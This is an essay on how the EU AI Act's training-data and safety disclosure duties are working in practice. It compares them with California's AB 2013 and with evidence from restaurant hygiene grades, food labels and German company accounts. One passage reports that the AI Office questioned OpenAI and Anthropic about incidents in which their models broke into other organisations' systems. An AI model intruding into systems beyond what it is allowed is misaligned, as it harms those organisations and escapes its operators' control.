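Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the Act's two tiers. Every provider must write technical documentation, tell firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the model's training content. The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 operations. Their developers must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

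A developer that releases its model under an open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties if it meets certain conditions and the model does not carry systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, so the exemption removes only documentation that the public would not have seen.

Most of the rest is confidential. Some of it goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for enforcing these rules, and some goes to other companies.

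| Document | Who must produce it | Who reads it | Purposes it can serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of training content | Every provider | The public | Comparing developers and learning about the industry, if the summaries are specific enough |
| Account of what the model can and cannot do | Every provider, with an open-source exemption | Firms that build on the model | Comparison, by those firms only |
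| Technical documentation | Every provider, with an open-source exemption | The AI Office, when it asks | Evidence for policymakers |
| Risk assessments, test results, incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office | Holding a developer to its commitments; evidence for policymakers |

The insurer choosing between models A and B may get more information here than the general public. If it builds one of them into its own customer-service system, the developer must tell it about the model's limits. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that such firms can complain to the AI Office about a developer that breaks the rules. But nothing guarantees that the insurer will get failure rates that both developers measured in the same way.

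Journalists and researchers can read only the training summary, which covers data. A reader in Paris probably learns more about safety from SB 53, which makes large developers publish their frameworks, than from the AI Act.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

To show that they comply, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

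Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement reported by Euronews (2025) that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No large Chinese developer is on the list.

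Refusing to sign doesn't change a developer's legal duties, only how it proves that it has met them. The Commission says that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, infers from the AI Office's questions that it expects non-signatories to comply with the same three chapters in some other way. If he is right, Meta gained less by refusing than its statement suggests. Refusing makes even less difference to the public, because the training summary follows the same template whether or not a developer signed.

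### The first five training summaries

The template is a six-page form. A developer identifies itself and its model, lists its data sources (such as public data sets, private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data), and explains how it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content. The form asks for the amount of text only in three bands, and the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro are both listed in that band, so the answer no longer distinguishes a tiny model from a flagship.

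The duty to publish summaries of training content took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched the web, model repositories, developers' legal pages and technical reports for summaries published in the meantime. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none from those six. By 20 January 2026 they had found four summaries from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not claim to be a summary under the Act.

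They then scored all five against 242 checks. One evaluator gave each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance, and a second reviewed the results. The checks fed into two totals. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
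| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), a companion article by the same researchers, reports that four of the five documents pass. The study is slightly more critical of Bielik, whose developer referred readers to outside papers for details that belonged in the form, but it treats the problem as fixable. Microsoft's document is far less informative. Asked about its use of public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

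These scores measure how completely a developer filled in the form, and a complete form can still be false. Shen and colleagues explain why outsiders can rarely find out. Blankvoort and colleagues also counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers that go beyond the minimum, so a low score does not prove a breach of the law. They left out sections that did not apply, so Bria AI could score well while disclosing rather little, because it trained only on licensed data and the form has few questions about such data.

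More importantly, none of the four genuine summaries covered the models that most people use. A reader who averaged them would have put transparency at 88% but learned nothing about those models. Small open-source teams had completed the form, so its difficulty can't explain why companies with large legal departments had not.

Observance is uneven partly because of timing. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to produce summaries for models already on the European market before 2 August 2025, and Maynard thinks this mostly explained who had filed by the summer of 2026. But the later deadline cannot explain every case. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 that November. The duty had already taken effect, yet both companies published only brief descriptions like those they had published before. The more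 likely reason in these cases seems to be that fines were still months away.

### What changed when fines became possible

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported a large rise in public summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that lacked a summary the Lab thinks the Act requires.

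The number of summaries the Lab had found doubled between August and December, but the share of known cases with a summary fell from 66% (39 of 59) to 63% (80 of 126). The December figure slightly overstates the industry's compliance, because some of the 80 summaries describe old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries are not due until 2027.

All 46 missing summaries belong to companies that signed the Code in full, but this does not show that signatories comply less than other developers. The Lab's list is preliminary and seems to cover well-known signatories better than other developers. In August the Lab complained that Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei had released models without summaries, yet none of the four appears in December among the published or missing summaries. Nobody keeps a public register of the models that need a summary, so outsiders can only guess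 how many summaries should exist.

The leading developers did publish in the end, and their grades show how much they chose to say.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias | Signed | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Not on the list | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | Signed | C+ | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | Signed | C | C |
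| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Signed | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | Refused | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | D+ | D+ |

Signing the Code makes no visible difference to a developer's grades. Anthropic, which signed, and Meta, which refused, have nearly the same grades, and xAI scores slightly higher than OpenAI on usefulness even though it rejected the transparency chapter.

In August the Lab found that no developer named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which edition. A novelist therefore cannot tell from the summaries whether a developer copied her website. Phrases such as "may use" leave it unclear whether a developer took a precaution or merely could have. Google described whole families of models in a single document. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6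 Luna but had still not published one for GPT-5.6 Sol by December.

These documents are of limited use for comparing developers. A reader can learn that OpenAI and Meta train on user data and that the teams behind Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 do not, but not how much user data OpenAI and Meta use.

### What the Commission's questions have produced

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives "more than thirty" as the total for both sets. Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing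 the replies by October. The Lab described the investigation as still under way in early December.

Some of the companies that received the Commission's requests were Chinese. In August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent had summaries too. The requests may have caused this, but outsiders can't check because the Commission has not named the companies it wrote to.

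The Lab's December list includes only four companies with no summary: IBM, WRITER, ServiceNow and Almawave. The Commission apparently knew of many more in August. Because their names are secret, readers cannot tell a non-compliant developer from one whose summaries are not due until 2027.

The safety questions have also produced information that only officials receive. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to both companies about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, maintains that the Act's rules apply throughout a model's life.

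The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers only if those fail, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). These talks may well get better information from a developer than a threat would, but the public sees none of it unless the AI Office insists on a better summary at the end.

### A California law without a size threshold

California has its own training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect the same day as SB 53. It requires the developer of any generative AI system available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law has no revenue or compute threshold.

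In principle, this is close to the situation of Grossman's apple seller. A developer can truthfully say that it never ran a test for cyberattacks, but it can hardly claim to have trained on nothing, so almost no developer has an innocent reason for silence about its training data. One exception is a developer that builds on someone else's model. SpeakLeash, for example, made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model and may not know what Mistral trained on. If coverage were the only problem, AB 2013 should have produced informative filings.

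PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed broad descriptions that kept close to the statute's words "high-level summary" and gave no details of particular data sets. A developer can therefore withhold details in its filing without needing an exemption.

xAI objected even to this much. It sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of the law as "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it builds its models.

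In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had grounds to sue, since the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But xAI also had to show that it would probably win, and the judge complained that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company that claims a trade secret has to identify the secret, and xAI had argued mostly about the industry in general. The judge still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

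xAI appealed, and outside groups were still filing briefs in July. Much turns on whether a training summary resembles an ingredient label. American courts are lenient towards laws that make a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that AB 2013 is such a law, and xAI denies that the summaries are commercial speech at all. The brief warns that the court's reasoning will affect other AI disclosure laws as well, so a win for xAI could matter well beyond training data.

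xAI has published European summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model. Because these summaries are public, their contents are no longer secret in California either. AB 2013 may require more disclosure, but the European summaries make it harder to believe that any summary of training data would destroy the company's secrets.

### Whether developers stay out of Europe instead

A developer that dislikes a disclosure rule could also keep its models out of the market. If many did, the broad European duty would have narrow coverage, and Europeans would lose both the models and the information.

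*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is the best available test. The researchers collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and checked whether each American release was delayed or withheld in Europe. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the cases.

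The British figures are a useful comparison because the United Kingdom has similar data protection law but is outside the AI Act. If developers were avoiding the Act's disclosure duties, delays should have grown in the European Union after August 2025 while staying level in Britain, but delays generally fell over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market, though they limited a few specialised or powerful models to selected customers.

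The study is decent evidence about a weak rule. It covers only ten months in which the AI Act's duties applied, and it ends before the Commission could fine anyone. The four companies it covers also have much European business to lose. A small American developer with few European customers, or a Chinese developer, might decide differently.

Developers had little reason to give up revenue in the European Union to avoid a form they could ignore for a year and then answer vaguely. Meta had stayed away the most, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases there, and it refused to sign the Code. It has still published training summaries for three of its Muse models, and each received a D+ for usefulness.

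## How diners and shoppers read a missing grade or label

Leaving part of a disclosure form blank hurts a developer only if readers think less of the developer for it. No study appears to have tested whether companies that buy AI models react this way, but economists have tested whether diners, shoppers and laboratory volunteers do.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to introduce hygiene grades. From 16 January 1998, inspectors left a card after every inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. For scores below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter.

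Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the card. By the end of 1998, cities with about 80% of the restaurants required it, though many had taken several months to do so. Elsewhere, restaurants had the same inspections and got the same cards but did not have to display them.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used this difference to compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure. They matched the county's inspection records for 1996 to 1998 with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants, and compared each restaurant before and after the cards arrived. Adjusted for changes in the scoring rules, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.3 points where it was voluntary.

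Unraveling would produce a small gap like this one, but Jin and Leslie do not conclude that it did. Restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected disclosure to become mandatory within months and cleaned their kitchens in advance.

Revenue is better evidence of what diners thought. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. After the cards were introduced, hygiene did affect revenue, but mainly where restaurants had to display them.

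| Grade | Change in revenue, display compulsory | Change in revenue, display voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| B | +0.7% | Not reliably different from A |
| C | −1% | Not reliably different from A |

When restaurants had to display their grades, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant and a B was worth very little. When display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or a C did about as well as those with an A, as far as the data can show. If diners had taken a missing card as a sign of a poor grade, the B and C restaurants should have done worse than the A restaurants whether or not they displayed their cards.

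Jin and Leslie suggest that diners misunderstood the rule. News reports stressed the mandatory display of grade cards and did not explain that many cities had left it voluntary. A diner who saw no card could therefore assume that the inspector had not yet visited.

Early in 1998, diners could sensibly guess that a restaurant displaying no card had none to show. That was true of about 85% of restaurants in the first quarter, but only 4% by the last. The formula for innocent silence, t = √p/(1 + √p), gives a rough idea of how much the right inference changed. Here p is the share of restaurants with no card to show, and t is the share of those with a card, starting from the lowest grades, that can hide it. As p fell from 0.85 to 0.04, t fell from 48% to 17%. Diners should have become much more suspicious of a missing card over the year, but that required knowing how quickly the inspectors were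 working and what their own city had decided.

This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture. The regressions use each restaurant's grade and its city's rule, not whether the restaurant displayed its card. The estimates for B and C restaurants in the voluntary cities are also somewhat below the estimate for A restaurants, though the difference could be due to chance. Diners may have penalised restaurants a little for a missing card, but they seem to have done so less than for a visible B or C.

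### The dispute over hospital admissions

Jin and Leslie are best known for a different result, that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the hospital result was probably wrong and that officials or commentators had cited it in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

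Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illness. The longer record includes a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked around 1994, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single large ranch. Illness was already falling when Los Angeles introduced grade cards, and it fell in neighbouring counties too. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

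Ho and colleagues then ran the original calculation on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grading in 1998, and found a fall about as large as the one for Los Angeles. The calculation also assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. Once they removed that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect of grading disappeared.

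Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that grading may also have affected nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this hard to believe because inspectors needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect appears at full strength across the region in the first quarter of 1998. The egg outbreak is the more likely explanation.

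Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so those stand. But the hospital data were the main independent check on whether higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. That check matters because, after the cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a fault to spare restaurants a B. They also found a 19% fall in faults with ventilation, lighting and other parts of the building, which an inspector can't easily ignore, so some of the improvement was probably real.

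The loss of the health result matters little to the question of how people interpret a missing grade, because the evidence on that question comes from revenue. It matters more to the claim that publishing grades makes people safer.

### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Researchers can run a cleaner test in supermarkets because they can see which products carried a label. Before the federal Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition facts on most products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the act made labels compulsory.

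Before labels became compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Unraveling had therefore begun but was far from complete. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and shoppers could not tell the moderately fatty from the very fatty. When labels became compulsory, sales of the dressings with the most fat fell significantly.

That fall shows that they had benefited from the lack of labels. If shoppers had assumed that any unlabelled dressing was as fatty as a dressing could be, they would have learned nothing worse from the new labels.

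A high-fat dressing's loss of sales after labelling does not show that shoppers had been gullible. Suppose three unlabelled dressings have 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly expect an average of 14. When the labels appear, the 18-gram dressing loses customers even though shoppers had judged the group correctly. It is harder to explain why the maker of the 10-gram dressing had not labelled it earlier, since it could have gained by doing so. Mathios notes that labels were cheap and credible, so cost is a poor explanation. Perhaps the maker feared that 10 grams would look bad beside the low-fat brands, or perhaps shoppers were not suspicious enough of unlabelled dressings to make a middling result worth publishing.

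A developer whose safeguards fail in 10% of tests may be in the same position as that maker when a rival has published a 3% failure rate. If buyers aren't suspicious of developers that publish nothing, the middling developer won't publish its rate either, and buyers can't tell the worst developers from middling ones.

*Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior*, a newer study, uses the staggered arrival of labelled and unlabelled packets on the shelves to measure the effect of compulsory warning labels. The warnings reduced demand for breakfast cereals, but the results for chocolates and cookies were inconclusive. The study concludes that warnings probably work when they are unexpected. Few people need a label to learn that chocolate is unhealthy, but a breakfast cereal can look healthier than it is. By the same logic, a missing safety report does most harm when buyers already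 assume the model is harmless, as they might with a small model built for a narrow task.

### Good restaurants that stay silent

Los Angeles diners may have misread a missing grade card because they did not know the rule. The salad dressings highest in fat were among those without labels, as theory predicts, but in Maricopa County, Arizona, many of the restaurants that did not disclose their grades were among the best.

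The county introduced voluntary hygiene grades in 2011. Restaurants still had to admit inspectors, but could choose whether to have their grade posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58% of those under the new system led to a posted grade.

The model of innocent silence makes it possible to say how odd this is. The silent share of all firms in that model is p + (1 − p)t. Since 1 − p equals (1 − √p)(1 + √p), putting in the formula for t gives

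p + (1 − √p)√p = √p.

If 42% of restaurants are silent, p, the share with no result to disclose, must be 0.42², or about 18%. But the county inspects every restaurant. The model would also be wrong about which restaurants stay silent, because it predicts that all the good ones disclose.

According to the American Economic Association, many of the restaurants with the best results chose not to disclose them. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is a mixture of signalling and countersignalling. The weaker A restaurants and the stronger B restaurants post their grades to stand out from those below them. The best A restaurants don't post theirs because customers have other reasons to trust them, and posting an A would group them with restaurants that barely earned one.

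A diner who assumes the worst about every Maricopa restaurant without a grade will therefore make mistakes too. Bad restaurants can also hide among the good ones that have no grade, much as they could in Los Angeles among restaurants still waiting for an inspector.

Countersignalling is less likely among AI developers, at least for safety, because even regular customers have not seen a developer test its models for biological weapons risks, whereas a restaurant's regulars have eaten its food. A company with a strong general reputation might still decide it doesn't need to publish, and a buyer could not easily tell whether it was confident or hiding something.

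Restaurants in San Francisco could not choose whether to disclose their hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the city's scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added an alert only to the pages of restaurants with poor scores, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Diners can reasonably find it reassuring to see no alert, because the city's inspectors determine which restaurants score poorly. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to receive another.

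### Guessing a hidden number

In a real market, people may ignore a missing grade because they don't care about hygiene, didn't notice that the window had no grade, or for many other reasons. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) removed most of these reasons by using a simple two-person game.

One player, the sender, sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the number, and the sender earns more the higher the guess is. Both players know these rules, so the receiver knows that a silent sender has chosen to hide the number. By the logic of unraveling, the receiver should always take silence to mean 1.

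Senders revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. When a sender withheld a number, many receivers guessed too high. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would behave, so it was reasonable for them to withhold low numbers.

A small error by receivers is enough to keep information hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that receivers guess 2 whenever a sender is silent. Senders with a 1 gain by hiding it, and senders with a 2 do equally well either way. If all the 1s and half of the 2s stay hidden, 30% of senders are silent, and their average number is

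(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 ≈ 1.33.

Receivers are then too high by two thirds of a point, although a guess of 2 out of 5 probably felt cautious to them.

Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what silent senders had been hiding, so senders had less to gain from staying silent. Without this feedback, many receivers kept making the same mistake.

Feedback is scarce in the markets where disclosure matters most. A diner with food poisoning may not know which meal caused it, and a shopper cannot see how much fat is in a dressing. Telling readers the rules will not be enough on its own, because the experiment's receivers knew the rules perfectly and still trusted silent senders too much. Readers are most likely to be misled when they do not know whether a silent firm has a result, have no reason to expect a bad one, and never find out afterwards. If they know that every firm has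 a result, they can infer more from silence, but they may still not be suspicious enough.

### How buyers of AI models differ

Unlike a diner, the insurer choosing between models A and B has purchasing staff who can ask B's developer whether it ran the test and what it found. A refusal to answer is more revealing than an empty web page, because the developer can no longer claim that nobody was interested. A false answer could also have legal consequences if the insurer relied on it when signing a contract. Professional buyers may therefore be closer than diners to Grossman's customer, who knows that the seller has counted the apples.

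But the answer may stay private, in which case the insurer gets its comparison while policymakers and smaller customers learn nothing. A buyer with little bargaining power may not get an answer at all.

The small number of AI developers also helps buyers. A purchasing team can investigate four or five developers and find out which of them the law binds, while a diner can't investigate 20,000 restaurants. But if only two models can do the job and both developers are silent, the insurer may have to buy from one of them anyway, in which case its suspicion won't change how either developer behaves.

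AI safety also has no equivalent of the Los Angeles grade card. The county inspected every restaurant and summarized the results as a letter that anyone could understand, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests.

The standard format may have mattered as much as compulsion. Jin and Leslie point out that before 1998 any restaurant could have displayed its inspection score on a home-made poster, but restaurants did not. When the county supplied a standard card, scores rose even where display was voluntary. Those restaurants may have improved because they expected display to become mandatory, but the evidence still gives some reason to think that exempt developers would publish more if they had a recognised test and reporting format.

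Professional buyers get no better feedback on rare accidents than diners do. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing its customer a serious incident, and a careless developer's model has a 3% chance. An insurer buys from a silent developer that it thinks is equally likely to be careful or careless, and ten years pass without an incident. The chance of this is 0.99^10, or about 90%, if the developer is careful and 0.97^10, or about 74%, if it is careless. The insurer's confidence that the developer is careful should therefore rise from 50% to only 55%. In practice, the insurer will have replaced the model long before then.

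An experiment could measure how far professional buyers repeat the diners' mistake. Researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between two similar models, one with a mediocre safety report and one with none. They could tell some managers that the developer with no report is exempt, tell others that it is breaking the law, and give the rest no explanation. If the managers given no explanation choose the model without a report as often as those told its developer is exempt, then non-compliant developers are benefiting from the exemption too.

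## How exempt companies respond when rivals must publish accounts

A disclosure rule could also lead exempt companies to publish less, because buyers and lenders can judge them by what their rivals publish. If the accounts of nine haulage firms in a town show thin profits and heavy debts, a bank has a fair idea of the tenth firm's finances before it asks. The tenth firm may then see little point in publishing its own accounts, even if it would have published them when nobody else did.

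The best evidence on whether this happens concerns company accounts, and most of it comes from Germany.

### Germany's size thresholds and the reform of 2007

German law requires limited-liability companies to publish annual accounts, because creditors have limited means of recovering their money if a company fails. Firms with unlimited liability, such as ordinary partnerships, are exempt.

What a limited company must publish depends on its size. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) studies years in which a company counted as medium-sized if it exceeded two of three limits for two years running: €4.84 million in total assets, €9.68 million in sales and 50 employees. A company with €6 million in assets, €9 million in sales and 45 employees was therefore small, but would become medium-sized if it hired ten more people and kept them. Small companies had to publish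 only a condensed, unaudited balance sheet with short notes, while medium-sized ones had to publish a detailed, audited balance sheet, an income statement, longer notes and a management report.

These duties dated from the 1980s, but for twenty years only 5–10% of companies complied. Local courts had no mandate to look for offenders, and fines were negligible. In 2007, under pressure from the European Union, Germany gave enforcement to its Ministry of Justice, opened a free online register and introduced escalating fines. Compliance rose above 90%, and the public could read the accounts of more than 900,000 companies for the first time.

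### Exempt firms in a credit bureau's files

Creditreform, Germany's largest corporate credit bureau, sells information about whether businesses are likely to pay their bills. It collects accounts both from the public register and privately. Breuer and colleagues used its records for 2000 to 2011 to identify the firms whose full accounts it held. Firms with unlimited liability were exempt before and after the reform, so the reform could affect their disclosure only indirectly.

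After the reform, the share of limited companies whose accounts the bureau held rose by 28 percentage points from a base of 41%, or by 68%. For exempt firms, the share fell by 14 points from a base of 31%, or by 43%. The timing is consistent with the reform having caused these changes. The two groups had moved in parallel before it, and the exempt firms' share barely changed for the 2006 accounts, which limited companies published only in late 2007, and then dropped.

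These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on the total. About 56% of the firms in the data had unlimited liability.

| Per 100 firms | Accounts held before | Accounts held after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44 limited companies | 18.2 | 30.6 |
| 56 exempt firms | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| All | 35.7 | 40.5 |

The bureau gained 12.4 sets of accounts and lost 7.6, so crowding out cancelled about three fifths of the gain.

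The public probably did better than the bureau, because much of the information the bureau lost had reached it privately, while the accounts it gained were open to anyone. The files don't show that exempt firms became more secretive, because the bureau may have stopped asking them for information. When it has no accounts for a firm, it estimates the firm's assets, sales and staff from other firms' accounts in the same industry, and it had many more of these accounts after 2007.

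### Small companies just below the threshold

To find out whether companies themselves published less, Breuer and colleagues examined limited companies' filings for 2008 to 2011. They needed to estimate how much a small company would have published if its medium-sized rivals had been free to choose how much to publish. They based this estimate on larger companies, with about €66 million in assets, which publish more than the law requires and have little to gain from medium-sized companies' accounts. These larger companies' filings averaged about 19,000 characters and attracted about 52 clicks on the official website, or roughly 365 characters per click. At that rate, a company whose filing attracts 22 clicks should publish about 22 × 365 = 8,030 characters if it is free to choose.

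Medium-sized companies just above the threshold published about 8,440 characters (65%) more than this method predicts. Small companies just below it published about 3,580 characters (35%) fewer than predicted, a difference of a little over a page of text. Together, the two results suggest that when regulated companies publish 10% more, similar exempt ones publish about 5% less.

The estimated shortfall depends on the assumption that readers of small and large companies' accounts want the same amount of text per click. The comparisons between industries and places are more convincing because this assumption cancels out. The gap between small and medium-sized companies was wider in industries where firms' assets tend to grow and shrink together, and in local trades with more medium-sized companies. It was also wider where the law had pushed medium-sized companies furthest beyond what they would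 have chosen to publish. In these settings, small companies also filed later and were less likely to volunteer their sales figures. These patterns are what one would expect if readers were learning about small companies from their rivals' accounts.

Some German companies keep themselves small to stay under the threshold and keep their accounts private, but this does not seem to explain the shortfall. It begins at around €1 million in assets, far below the €4.84 million limit, and is largest in crowded markets, where secrecy is worth least. Breuer and colleagues also checked two other size limits where the rules change little, and mostly found no crowding out.

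Near the threshold, the rule leads a medium-sized company to publish 8,440 more characters and a small, exempt company to publish 3,580 fewer, a net gain of 4,860 for one company of each size. The gain would disappear if there were 2.4 small companies for every medium-sized one. This calculation can't be extended to the whole economy, because the smallest companies have little voluntary disclosure to withdraw, but it shows that a rule's effect on total disclosure depends partly on how many exempt firms are close to the firms it binds.

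### Why a silent company gains from its rivals' reports

Investors learn about one company from another's disclosures. In *Intertemporal Variation in the Externalities of Peer-Firm Disclosures*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Shroff, Verdi and Yost describe what happened when private American companies that investors knew little about first sold bonds to the public. In industries where rivals disclosed more, the companies' bond yields were 15% lower in the year of issue. By the third year, when the companies had published a lot about themselves, the difference had fallen to 2%.

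Share issues provide a sharper test. Before 2005, American law restricted what a listed company could say around the time it issued new shares. Trading costs usually rose during this quiet period because investors were less certain of the company's value. Disclosures by rivals made this increase smaller. After a reform relaxed the restrictions, rivals' disclosures during the quiet period no longer had this effect.

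So spillover and crowding out are compatible, and the first can cause the second. Admati and Pfleiderer (2000) worked out the theory on which the German study relies, and a simplified version shows the logic. Let h be the precision with which readers can judge an exempt company from other sources, and s the precision it adds through its own disclosure. (Precision is one divided by the variance, and the precision of independent sources adds up.) The company loses b/(h + s) because lenders and customers are unsure about it, and disclosure costs it cs. It chooses s to make the sum

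b/(h + s) + cs

as small as possible, which gives

h + s = √(b/c).

If b/c is 16, the company discloses until readers' total precision is 4. When h is 1, it supplies the other 3 itself. If rivals' reports raise h to 2, it supplies only 2, which cuts its disclosure costs by a third and leaves readers exactly as well informed about it as before. Once h reaches 4, the company publishes nothing, and only spillover beyond that point makes readers better informed about it.

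In this model, crowding out doesn't harm readers, because they learn more about the regulated companies and no less about the exempt one. But b covers only readers whose doubts cost the company money. A bank with hundreds of borrowers may be content with an industry average, while an employee wants to know whether her own employer is about to fail.

Averages are also least accurate for unusual firms. Creditreform's estimate will be close for a typical haulier but badly wrong for one with hidden debts. Readers may therefore know more about an industry as a whole but less about the firms most likely to cause trouble.

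### What reporting costs smaller companies

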